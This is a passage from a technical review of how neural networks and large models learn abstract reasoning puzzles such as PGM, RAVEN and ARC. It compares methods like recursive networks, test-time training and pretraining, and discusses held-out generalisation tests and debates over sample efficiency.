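with β = 10 in their main experiment. This raised WReN's accuracy from 62.6% to 76.9%. WReN was right on 87.4% of puzzles when it predicted the labels correctly and on only 34.8% when it didn't. That difference alone doesn't prove that naming the rule helps, since easy puzzles are probably easier in both respects, but the overall gain does.

The effect on RAVEN is less consistent. Zhuo and Kankanhalli list results for LEN, a network that compares panels in threes, alongside WReN:

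| Network | PGM, answers only | PGM, with labels | RAVEN, answers only | RAVEN, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 62.6% | 76.9% | 17.9% | 34.0% |
| LEN | 68.1% | 82.3% | 72.9% | 59.4% |

The most likely reason for LEN's drop is that RAVEN's labels contain very little information about the rules. PGM puzzles have few rules, so the digits in their labels often identify the rules exactly. RAVEN puzzles have many more, partly because "constant" counts as a rule. Kim and colleagues point out that the digits for shape, size and colour are therefore always 1, which gives the network no information.

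The remaining digits encode which relations occur but not which attribute each one governs. Suppose that shape is constant, size follows a progression and colour follows an arithmetic rule. All six ways of assigning these three relations to the three attributes give the same digits. A network can predict the digits correctly without inferring what the answer should look like.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk found that labels no longer hurt accuracy on RAVEN-style matrices when each combination of relation and attribute had its own digit. This is good evidence that the earlier encoding caused the problem. Labels may also lower a network's score on RAVEN by pushing it towards the rules and away from the majority vote, but this can't be the full explanation, because several studies found that labels also lowered accuracy on repaired versions of the dataset.

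WReN probably improved on RAVEN because it had learned so little from the answers. Even vague labels can help a network that would otherwise be near chance. WReN's accuracy on single central objects rose from 15.4% to 58.4%, but on three of the other layouts it rose only from between 11% and 15% to between 20% and 23%.

### Rules that the training data leave out

Augmentation can teach a network to ignore a difference that the designer already knows is irrelevant, but it can't supply a relation that is missing from the training puzzles. A valid recoloured or rearranged copy of a progression is still a progression, so no number of copies will give the network an example of XOR.

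It also helps less with a shortage of objects than it may seem. In a same-different task with five training objects, swapping one object for another only produces one of the same 25 pairs. Getting new pairs requires adding new objects or distorting the old ones enough to make them new, and choosing the distortion again depends on knowing which differences matter.

Naming the rules has a similar limit. Barrett and colleagues tested WReN with and without labels on versions of PGM that leave different things out of training:

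| What is new in the test puzzles | Answers only | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes or shades between familiar ones | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Pairs of familiar rules | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Pairs of familiar attributes | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Combinations of relation, object and attribute | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 12.5% | 13.0% |
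| Sizes or shades beyond the familiar range | 17.2% | 15.5% |

Labels help a good deal when the test combines rules or attributes that the network knows separately, but they make almost no difference when a rule applies to something new. When the training puzzles had no rules about the colour of shapes, labels raised accuracy on familiar kinds of puzzle from 59.1% to 85.2%, but accuracy on the new kinds stayed at chance. A designer could fix this by adding such rules to the training puzzles, but they would then no longer be new to the network.

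## Puzzles that come with only a few demonstrations

Altered copies and labels cannot supply a rule that is missing from the training puzzles. Rules are normally missing in this way in ARC, where each puzzle has its own rule and the solver sees about three demonstrations of it before having to apply it.

### A small ARC-style puzzle

In the puzzle below, 0 stands for a black cell, 5 for grey and 3 for green. Each column shows a pair of three-row grids, and the arrows separate the input from the output.

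| Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5500 → 5500 | 0505 → 0303 | 0555 → 0555 | 5055 → ? |
| 5005 → 5003 | 0500 → 0300 | 0000 → 0000 | 5000 → ? |
| 0000 → 0000 | 0000 → 0000 | 5505 → 3303 | 5005 → ? |

After the first demonstration, the rule could be that single cells turn green, or that the rightmost object does. The second demonstration rules out both, because a pair of cells on the left turns green too. In the first two demonstrations, only an L-shaped group stays grey, but in the third, a straight line of three does too. The simplest remaining rule is that groups of fewer than three touching cells turn green, so the rows of the answer are 5033, 5000 and 5003.

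ARC gives no credit for a partly correct grid. If a network gets 95% of cells right and its mistakes are independent, it will get a 12-cell grid entirely right 54% of the time, but a 10×10 grid only 0.6% of the time.

The rule in this example comes from a real ARC puzzle, one of 75 from ARC's training set used in a study of 260 people, *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026). A supervised group of 40 people solved about 90% of the puzzles, and an online group of 220 solved about 80%. These figures are a little high, because participants had three attempts with feedback and the online group excluded anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer. Practice did not help, and accuracy fell slightly over the session. The average person solves 60.2% of ARC's evaluation puzzles, which most of the scores below refer to, according to figures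 cited in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024).

### How small recursive networks train

In 2025, two small networks did surprisingly well on ARC without any pretraining. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the first, HRM, which has 27 million weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million. Both are recursive, meaning that they apply the same weights again and again to revise an answer. Their training follows the same steps:

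1. The researchers collect 960 puzzles: 400 from ARC-AGI-1's training set, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation puzzles on which they will score the network. From the evaluation puzzles they take the demonstrations but not the answers.
2. A program makes about 1,000 versions of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting and recolouring all its grids in the same way. The puzzle above has 5,760 possible versions, since there are 8 ways to turn or flip it and 10 × 9 × 8 ways to choose its three colours.
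3. The program splits each version into single input-output pairs, and each pair becomes a training instance. The network receives one input grid and has to produce the output grid, without the other demonstrations.
4. Each version also gets a code, a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts along with the network's weights. All pairs from one version share the same code. Recoloured copies need separate codes, because in one of them small groups might turn red instead of green.
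5. To solve a test input, the trained network predicts an output for each of the 1,000 versions. The program undoes the rotation, reflection and recolouring of each prediction, and submits the two most common grids. If 300 predictions agree on one grid and 120 on another, while the rest are scattered, those two grids are the network's two attempts.

The network therefore trains on the same puzzles it is tested on. In the example above, it would train on the three demonstrations and their altered copies, and only the answer to the test input would stay hidden. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, does not consider this a leak, because the test answers never enter training. But a new puzzle requires a new round of training. In an August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize calls it a major limitation that HRM works only on puzzles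 whose codes it has already learned.

The revision process is simplest in TRM. The network keeps the input x, which includes the code, along with its current answer y and a set of working values z. It repeats two updates:

z ← net(x, y, z), six times
y ← net(y, z), once.

Three rounds of this make one improvement step, and the network takes up to 16 steps. During training, the program compares y with the correct output after every step, so the network learns to improve answers that are partly wrong. Over 16 steps the same two layers run 336 times, so TRM has the depth of a 672-layer network but very few weights to fit.

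Having fewer weights seems to help when training puzzles are scarce. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained networks on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, a two-layer network scored 87.4% and a four-layer network with about the same total depth scored 79.5%. She attributes the difference to overfitting.

However, the figure of 7 million excludes the codes. With 960 puzzles in 1,000 versions each, there are about 960,000 codes of 512 numbers, or about 490 million numbers. Most of what TRM can store about particular puzzles is therefore outside the network itself.

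On ARC-AGI-1, HRM scored 40.3% and TRM 44.6%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they scored 5.0% and 7.8%. A network of HRM's size that answers without revising scored 21.0% and 0% on the two benchmarks, respectively. Training TRM took about three days on four H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. That is about 43 minutes of processor time for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles.

### What the copies, the vote and the code contribute

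When ARC Prize retrained HRM only on the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out the other 560 puzzles, which have different rules, accuracy fell from 41% to 31%. HRM evidently gets most of its accuracy from the demonstrations of the puzzles it will have to solve.

HRM needed the altered copies, but fewer than 1,000 per puzzle. With 300 it came close to its best score, and with 30 it was within 4%. The hierarchy in HRM's name, a slow network that guides a fast one, added little. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points. Revising the answer helped much more, with a single revision adding 13 points. Most of this benefit came from training with revisions, which improved the score by over 15 points even when the network answered without revising.

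HRM's score also dropped to 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and to 2% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considers the first drop on the high side of normal variation, because it has not matched the two ARC-AGI-1 sets for difficulty.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize released. They allowed one attempt per puzzle instead of two, so their scores are slightly lower than Jolicoeur-Martineau's.

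| Change to the trained TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (1,000 versions and a vote) | 40.00% |
| Original version only, no vote | 29.25% |
| Same blank code for every puzzle | 0% |
| Random code from another puzzle | 0% |

The vote adds 10.75 points, about a quarter of the total. It tends to favour the correct grid even when most predictions are wrong, because a correct rule should give the same answer in every version while mistakes vary.

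Replacing the code reduces accuracy to zero. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the code acts as a key to a stored program for each puzzle, and that the network runs the program the code selects. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not examine the network's internal values.

The zero is not very surprising, because at test time the network receives a single input grid, and nothing in that grid indicates what to do with it. In the example above, a person who saw only the test input could not know that any cell should turn green. With the wrong code, the network lacks the information from the demonstrations and may also apply another puzzle's rule. The result shows where TRM stores what it learned from the demonstrations, but not whether it learned the rule or something more superficial.

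Roye-Azar and colleagues also read out TRM's answer after each round of revision. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first round and 40.50% after the fourth, and it did not change in later rounds. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding for HRM that revision matters mainly during training.

Their comparison of training with and without altered copies is very early evidence, because they stopped after 2,500 of about 778,000 scheduled steps. The network trained without copies had solved 0.38% of puzzles, and the one trained with 1,000 copies had solved none. When they counted a puzzle as solved if any of 1,000 predictions was right, the network trained without copies still scored 0.38%, and the one trained with them scored 1.63%. The differences are only a handful of the 400 puzzles. They may mean that copies first make a network's guesses more varied and only later make them more accurate, but ARC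 Prize's experiments with fully trained networks are a much better guide to how much copies help.

### What limits recursive networks

HRM, TRM and a third design, URM, which *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced, differ in several ways at once. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, September 2026) compared the three on the same data, along with a network that doesn't revise its answers and the paper's new recursive network, which has 13.6 million weights. The table shows accuracy with two attempts.

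| Network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku (one attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 33.5% | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| HRM | 40.3% | 4.2% | 50.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 2.5% | 87.4% |
| URM | 53.3% | 7.5% | 77.6% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network | 59.5% | 11.7% | 98.4% |

Revision helps greatly on Sudoku and less on ARC-AGI-1, where the network already solves a third of the puzzles without it. The differences on ARC-AGI-2 are less certain. The scores are multiples of 1/120, so the best network solved 14 puzzles and TRM solved three, or 2.5%, compared with the 7.8% Jolicoeur-Martineau reported for TRM.

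Shakhvalieva and colleagues attribute their network's success to more stable training. To stabilise it, they limit how far a single revision can change the working values, pass the training signal back through only some of the revisions, and use large batches. But they tested these methods mostly on arithmetic, Sudoku and the Game of Life, a grid simulation with fixed rules. Their ARC network also had an extra layer for combining neighbouring cells and trained for 300,000 passes through the data, three times as many as TRM in the original study. It is therefore unclear which change raised the ARC scores.

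Making the network larger did not consistently help, and letting it revise for longer at test time did little for ARC. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* had also found that extra revisions hardly helped on ARC, and suggests that this is because ARC solutions usually take only a few transformations. If neither a larger network nor more revisions help, the shortage of demonstrations may be limiting these networks, though only an experiment that varies the number of demonstrations per puzzle could confirm this.

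### Fitting a network to a single puzzle

HRM and TRM learn from hundreds of puzzles at once. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) introduced CompressARC, which instead starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle's demonstrations and test input. It has just 76,000 weights.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. Its network turns a set of random numbers z into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training adjusts the weights and the distribution of z to reduce

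L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, 1)) + cross-entropy.

The first term measures how much information z has to contain about the puzzle. The second measures how much more information it would take to correct the network's mistakes in the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to the loss, so the network can fill it with anything.

In the example above, one could describe the three outputs by listing all 36 cells, but describing the inputs and adding that small groups turn green takes much less information. A network that has found the shorter description will tend to apply the same rule to the test input, because treating it differently would require more information.

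Liao and Gu followed this process in a puzzle where the solver has to colour boxes according to their position. After 150 training steps, the network gave nearby cells similar colours. After 350, most boxes had the right colour. By the end, only four of the 18 parts of z still contained information. These four parts encoded the positions of the dividing lines and the colour for each direction, much as a person might describe the rule. Liao and Gu call this a lucky run, since in some repetitions the network lost one of the four parts and then usually failed to find the answer.

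CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card, so all 400 puzzles would take five to six days. For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a standard image network, a U-Net, on the demonstrations of each puzzle, and it solved three puzzles (0.75%).

Most of the difference must come from what Liao and Gu built into CompressARC's network. It treats all colours, rotations, reflections and orders of the demonstrations alike, so it does not need altered copies to learn that these don't matter. It also has special operations for tasks such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu used ARC's training puzzles to decide which operations to include, which may partly explain why the network solved more of those puzzles (34.75%) than of the evaluation puzzles, even though it never trained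 on them.

### Training a language model on the demonstrations

A language model can read an ARC puzzle as text, with a digit for each cell, and try to continue the pattern. Test-time training adjusts the model's weights for each puzzle before it answers. Akyürek and colleagues did this by hiding the output of one demonstration and training the model to predict it from the others.

Three demonstrations yield six practice puzzles, since any of the three outputs can be hidden and the remaining two pairs can be shown in either order. Rotations and reflections bring the total to 48, and recolouring adds more. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 practice puzzles per original puzzle, and trained a separate small set of extra weights for each original puzzle.

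The method raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on the 400 evaluation puzzles. It reached 53.0% with a different model that other researchers had trained on ARC-like puzzles.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 puzzles with a smaller model. Test-time training multiplied the number of solved puzzles by about six. Without altered copies, the model solved 55% fewer. It solved 38% fewer when it trained on single input-output pairs, as HRM and TRM do, instead of complete practice puzzles. A practice puzzle trains the model to work out a rule from demonstrations, which it can do again with the real test input, while a single pair only trains it to reproduce one output. The model solved 24% fewer when all puzzles shared the same extra weights, probably because different rules interfered with one another.

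Adjusting to each puzzle is quick. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) lists 12 seconds per puzzle for one language model and 51 seconds for another, on a single consumer GPU. But the models had first trained for 15 and 98 hours, respectively, on an H100, using RE-ARC, a large set of generated examples of ARC's training puzzles. In that time, the first model could have adjusted to 4,500 puzzles and the second to about 6,900 on the consumer GPU, and to more on the H100, which is faster.

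### Current scores of large pretrained models

Large models that reason at length before answering have since overtaken all these methods. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark of the same name. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

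Systems that run offline on modest hardware have improved almost as much. In the yearly ARC Prize competition, entrants have no internet access and the test puzzles are hidden. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024). The 2025 competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% by combining synthetic puzzles, test-time training and parts based on TRM. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

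*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to run on four modest graphics processors within twelve hours. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs that turn the input grid into the output grid. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

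Writing programs makes good use of a few demonstrations because the solver can check each program against them before submitting an answer. In the example above, a program that turns only single cells green would fail on the second demonstration, so the model could discard it without knowing the test answer. TRM has no comparable check at test time and relies on the vote.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, drops the demonstrations. It consists of small games whose rules and goal the solver has to discover by playing. Scores depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long.

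| System | Date | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from an October 2026 EconoTimes article, and the GPT-6.2 Astra scores are the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. In the standard set-up, a model can select notes to carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of the 62.7% run as $26,000.

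Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. The system recorded which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out, and used this record as it played. It did not adjust its weights to the test games.

### Does pretraining replace the data or move it?

The table orders methods for ARC-AGI-1 by how much data they learned from. The comparison is rough because the methods also differ in design, and o3's score comes from a different, partly hidden set of puzzles.

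| Method | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | the test puzzle only | 20% |
| HRM, restricted | demonstrations of the 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| HRM | the same, plus 560 other puzzles | 41% |
| Akyürek and colleagues' model | text, synthetic puzzles and the test puzzle's demonstrations | 47.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | internet-scale data | 87.5% |

In one sense, pretraining replaces puzzle-specific data. WReN trained on more than a million PGM puzzles and still got over a third of new ones wrong, even though these followed rules it had seen in training. The best pretrained models now solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from about three demonstrations each. The competition scores are for hidden puzzles, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers.

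But general text alone is not enough to teach a model to solve these puzzles. Roye-Azar and colleagues took a language model with 8 billion weights, already trained on a vast amount of text, and fine-tuned it on ARC's original training puzzles, without altered copies or test-time training. It solved about 2% of the evaluation puzzles. TRM solved 29.25% without a vote, with less than a thousandth as many weights, not counting its codes. The comparison favours TRM, which had trained on a thousand versions of each puzzle and on the evaluation demonstrations.

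The more successful systems usually train on similar puzzles between general pretraining and the test, and a count of three demonstrations per puzzle doesn't include this training. Akyürek and colleagues generated synthetic puzzles for it, and NVARC did the same on a larger scale. Frieder's system also learned from records of its own model's attempts. For each competition, one of the submissions he selected used weights from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

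Commercial models have probably had similar practice, though their developers may not have intended it. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the instructions had not mentioned colours or ARC. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It believes that this helps such models with new ARC puzzles, but is not sure how much.

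So pretraining mostly moves the data to an earlier stage, where many puzzles can share it. A model that has already learned about objects, counting and symmetry only has to work out which of these ideas a new puzzle uses, and three demonstrations are often enough. People also bring such knowledge to the test, as CVR's human participants did. The scores can't show how much of a model's knowledge came from ordinary text and how much from ARC-like puzzles. Finding out would require pretraining the same model with and without such puzzles and comparing the two versions on ARC-AGI-2.

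## What the results show about general reasoning

How many examples a model needs is a separate question from how far its knowledge carries over to different puzzles. A network trained on enough puzzles can score very highly on an ordinary test set, but only a held-out test shows whether it can apply a rule to something its training never covered.

### PGM's held-out tests

PGM's seven held-out versions each have 1.2 million training puzzles, so training puzzles are never scarce. The table compares WReN's test scores, given above, with its accuracy on validation puzzles, which resemble the training puzzles. In every version except the standard one, each test puzzle involves something new. A triple combines a relation, an object type and an attribute.

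| Version | Left out of training | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | every second size and grey level | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Attribute pairs | 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Triple pairs | 40 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Triples | 7 of the 29 triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Line type | all rules about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
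| Shape colour | all rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | the upper half of the sizes and grey levels | 69.3% | 17.2% |

Barrett and colleagues conclude that WReN learned to combine familiar triples in new ways, at least to some extent, but could rarely work out an unfamiliar triple from its parts. They warn against comparing scores between versions, because the test puzzles may differ in difficulty. Differences in difficulty could also explain part of the gap within a row, but hardly drops of more than 40 points.

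The extrapolation result may have more to do with vision than with rules. A network that trained only on the lower half of the grey levels may not encode the other half properly, and Barrett and colleagues suspect something like this. Vision is a less likely explanation for the shape-colour result, because shapes in the training puzzles can have any of the grey levels. But their colour never follows a rule, and in many puzzles it varies at random as a distractor, so training rewards the network for ignoring it. WReN had no other source of information about colour, so its failure is to be expected.

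Barrett and colleagues think that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They add that people have limits too, and might not know what XOR means for sizes. They did not test either claim on people.

Later networks did far better on the standard version without doing better on the held-out ones, as these scores listed by Zhuo and Kankanhalli show:

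| Network | Standard | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 62.6% | 64.4% | 17.2% |
| DCNet | 68.6% | 59.7% | 17.8% |
| MLRN | 98.0% | 57.8% | 14.9% |

MLRN removes about 95% of WReN's error on the standard version and does slightly worse than WReN on the other two. Hahne and colleagues report a similarly large gap for ARNe, which scores 98.9% on validation puzzles and 17.8% on a generalisation test. They do not name the test, but the WReN scores they list beside it match those for PGM's extrapolation version.

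MLRN's 98.0% accuracy is good evidence that a network can learn PGM's rules for the values it trained on, but it is not evidence that MLRN has a general idea of progression. Training on another million puzzles with the same values would not give it one.

Transfer tests can also be misleading. Zhuo and Kankanhalli trained DCNet only on RAVEN puzzles with a single central object, and it scored 84.8% on puzzles with two objects side by side. The network may have transferred the shortcut of taking a majority vote among RAVEN's answer panels, which works in any layout.

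### Rules for attributes that never changed in training

In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) applied this kind of test to I-RAVEN, which needs far less computing power than PGM. Their A-I-RAVEN has ten held-out settings. In four of them, one attribute (colour, size, shape, or position together with number) stays constant along every row in training and follows a different rule in the test. For example, a network might train on rows of three grey or three black shapes, and then have to continue a row that goes from white to grey. Three more settings do the same with two attributes at once. In each of the last three, colour always follows one particular rule in training (progression, arithmetic or distribution of three) and never follows that rule in the test.

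They trained 13 networks on 42,000 puzzles per setting, with auxiliary labels. The table shows six of the networks in the first four settings.

| Network | I-RAVEN | Colour | Position and number | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 83.4% | 65.1% | 76.7% | 65.6% | 49.5% |
| DRNet | 90.9% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 54.3% | 44.3% |
| RelBase | 89.6% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 51.1% | 44.1% |
| PredRNet | 88.8% | 59.4% | 73.7% | 47.5% | 40.2% |
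| MRNet | 86.7% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| WReN | 18.4% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |

SCL, DRNet and RelBase perform best, averaging between 54% and 56% over all ten settings. Model size doesn't explain their success, since DRNet has 24.7 million weights and SCL only 0.6 million. Accuracy on I-RAVEN doesn't predict it either. MRNet does slightly better than SCL on the ordinary test but scores 45 points lower when the rule about size is new.

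SCL does much worse when two rules are new at once. In the three settings that test this, it scores between 94% and 97% on familiar puzzles, but only 40.8% on new rules for colour and size, 33.5% for size and shape, and 32.0% for colour and shape. In the three settings with a different training rule for colour, it scores between 60.0% and 75.6%.

These figures probably overstate how much the networks transferred. I-RAVEN's answer panels are balanced, so when an attribute varies among them, about half of the panels have its correct value. In a puzzle with one object per panel, a network that worked out everything except the shape could guess between the remaining answers and be right at least half the time. With two unknown attributes, it would be right at least a quarter of the time. SCL's 49.5% for shape and 32% to 41% for pairs are not far from what such a network would score. MRNet's 19.4%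 is well below that, perhaps because MRNet had learned to prefer a constant shape.

The position setting needs a similar correction. Position can change only in the three grid layouts, and the networks are almost perfect on the other four. SCL's 76.7% therefore implies an average between 45% and 50% on the three grid layouts.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained every network with the same settings and without augmentation, which makes the comparison consistent but may have disadvantaged some designs. For instance, STSN scored 59.0% on I-RAVEN in their experiments, compared with the 95.7% its designers reported.

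### When earlier puzzles reduce the number needed

The second dataset, I-RAVEN-Mesh, adds a pattern of one to twelve lines to each I-RAVEN panel. The number or position of the lines follows its own rule, and at least one wrong answer differs from the correct one only in its lines. A network that solved the rest of the puzzle but ignored the lines could therefore be right at most half the time.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained networks on fractions of this dataset, either from random weights or after training on all of I-RAVEN.

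| Mesh puzzles | DRNet, from scratch | DRNet, pretrained | SCL, from scratch | SCL, pretrained | MRNet, from scratch | MRNet, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 656 | 26.1% | 76.7% | 38.8% | 73.6% | 51.1% | 39.0% |
| 2,625 | 56.4% | 86.0% | 71.6% | 83.3% | 65.0% | 49.5% |
| 10,500 | 74.8% | 90.6% | 79.6% | 85.4% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| 42,000 | 83.9% | 92.9% | 80.9% | 86.8% | 79.5% | 71.2% |

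After pretraining, DRNet does better with 656 mesh puzzles than it does from scratch with 10,500. Its accuracy of 76.7% is also well above one half, so it must have learned something about the lines from those few puzzles. MRNet is the most accurate of the nine networks in this experiment when trained from scratch on 656 puzzles, but pretraining makes it worse at every training set size.

Learning curves for networks trained from random weights therefore don't show which network will make the best use of earlier knowledge. This matters when comparing networks with people, who always bring earlier knowledge to a new task.

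### The argument from sample efficiency

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced ARC, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Chollet reasons that a designer can easily produce skill at one fixed task by supplying more practice or building in the solution. In the extreme case, a large enough table of stored answers would get a perfect score. On this view, a high score shows little about intelligence unless we also know what the system started with and how much it practised.

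The definition counts built-in knowledge as well as practice, so some data-efficient designs may look less intelligent under it than their small training sets suggest. NVSA needs no puzzles to learn RAVEN's rules because its designers supplied them, and ESBN can learn same-different from four puzzles because a dot product already measures similarity. If most of the solution was built in, a small training set is no better a sign of intelligence than a high score. There is no agreed way to convert built-in knowledge into an equivalent number of puzzles.

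Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and limiting practice to an amount that a person might have. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, quote this advice and object that researchers routinely ignore it by using ARC to compare people with transformers, whose prior knowledge is radically different.

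Networks trained only on matrices also do badly on held-out tests, so the case against calling their skill general does not depend on accepting Chollet's definition. Someone who wants to know whether a system can solve a new problem today may reject that definition, because they may not care how the system learned, and a slow learner could still end up reasoning well. For them, the held-out tests are the important evidence.

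### Solving puzzles and grasping concepts

Odouard and Mitchell have a different objection to high scores. They argue that understanding a concept means being able to use it in many contexts. An ordinary test set can't check whether a network that solves a puzzle about sameness could recognise sameness elsewhere, though we assume that a person could and may be tempted to assume the same of a network.

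SCL and MRNet were trained on 30,000 RAVEN puzzles and then tested on hand-made variations of two concepts that occur in RAVEN. Both networks judge each answer separately, so they can't have inflated their scores by comparing the answers and picking the one with the most common features.

| Network | Ordinary RAVEN test | 210 sameness variations | 80 progression variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |
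| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |

Some of the variations require a kind of relation that RAVEN never uses. In one, the object inside each panel has the same shape as the object around it, which is a relation within a panel instead of between panels. A network with no training on such relations is unlikely to have learned to detect them. Other failures are harder to explain this way. Both networks got a puzzle wrong in which the number of objects rises along the row, even though RAVEN includes progressions in number.

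Odouard and Mitchell tested the program that came second in the first ARC competition, where it had solved 19% of the hidden tasks. They started from tasks it had solved and made variations on the concepts involved. The program solved four of 14 variations on "top and bottom" and one of 12 on "boundary". The samples are tiny, and Odouard and Mitchell offer the results only as an illustration.

The study's main weakness is that no people took the tests. Odouard and Mitchell believed that people would find the variations easy, which seems plausible from the examples. But a drop from 89% to 62% would mean less if people's scores also fell. Even so, the results are a good reason not to infer from a RAVEN score that a model grasps "sameness".

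### People's head start

Most defences of the networks begin by pointing out that people and networks trained from random weights do not start on equal terms. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that a five-year-old benefits from some 500 million years of evolution in visual processing. People group nearby or similar cells of a grid into objects without effort, while a network has to learn to do so. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues note that people bring everyday knowledge to the puzzles, while their network was trained on only a few relations and attributes.

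The reply is sound but limited. On CVR's odd-one-out rules, pretraining on a million images closed about a third of the gap between a network and people. An adult's experience may well explain much of the rest, since someone who has seen paint fade and the sky darken already knows that colour can change in steps. A network's need for many training puzzles is therefore poor evidence that it reasons badly. People's greater experience explains why a network fails on new attributes, but the network still cannot yet do what a person can.

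In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the difficulty is visual for large models that accept images. They used Mini-ARC, ACRE and Bongard-LOGO, three sets of puzzles with a few examples each. First, a model described each image in words without access to the others, so the descriptions could not give away the rule. Then a model solved the puzzle using the descriptions.

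The same model did significantly better with the two-stage method than with the images alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one solved the puzzles, accuracy came close to that of the strong model working alone. Wang and colleagues read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception.

That percentage probably overstates how many failures better vision would fix. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a failure counts as perceptual if the model misread a shape, even if it would also have missed the rule. The descriptions may also supply part of the reasoning. The instructions tell the model to focus on the kinds of things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, and choosing what to notice is a large part of solving an abstract puzzle. Still, the improvement would be hard to explain if the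 models' only weakness were finding rules.

Wang and colleagues also observe that people find ARC much harder when its grids appear as lists of digits. The format affects people's performance too, and the usual visual format happens to suit them.

### What matrices and ARC leave out

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's second objection applies whether or not a system solves the puzzles. They distinguish perceptual abstraction, such as recognising that two different drawings are both triangles, from conceptual abstraction, such as recognising that a clock, a thermometer and a yardstick are all measuring instruments, although no visible feature unites them. They place matrices and ARC between the two, but much closer to perceptual abstraction, and argue that science and mathematics depend mainly on conceptual abstraction.

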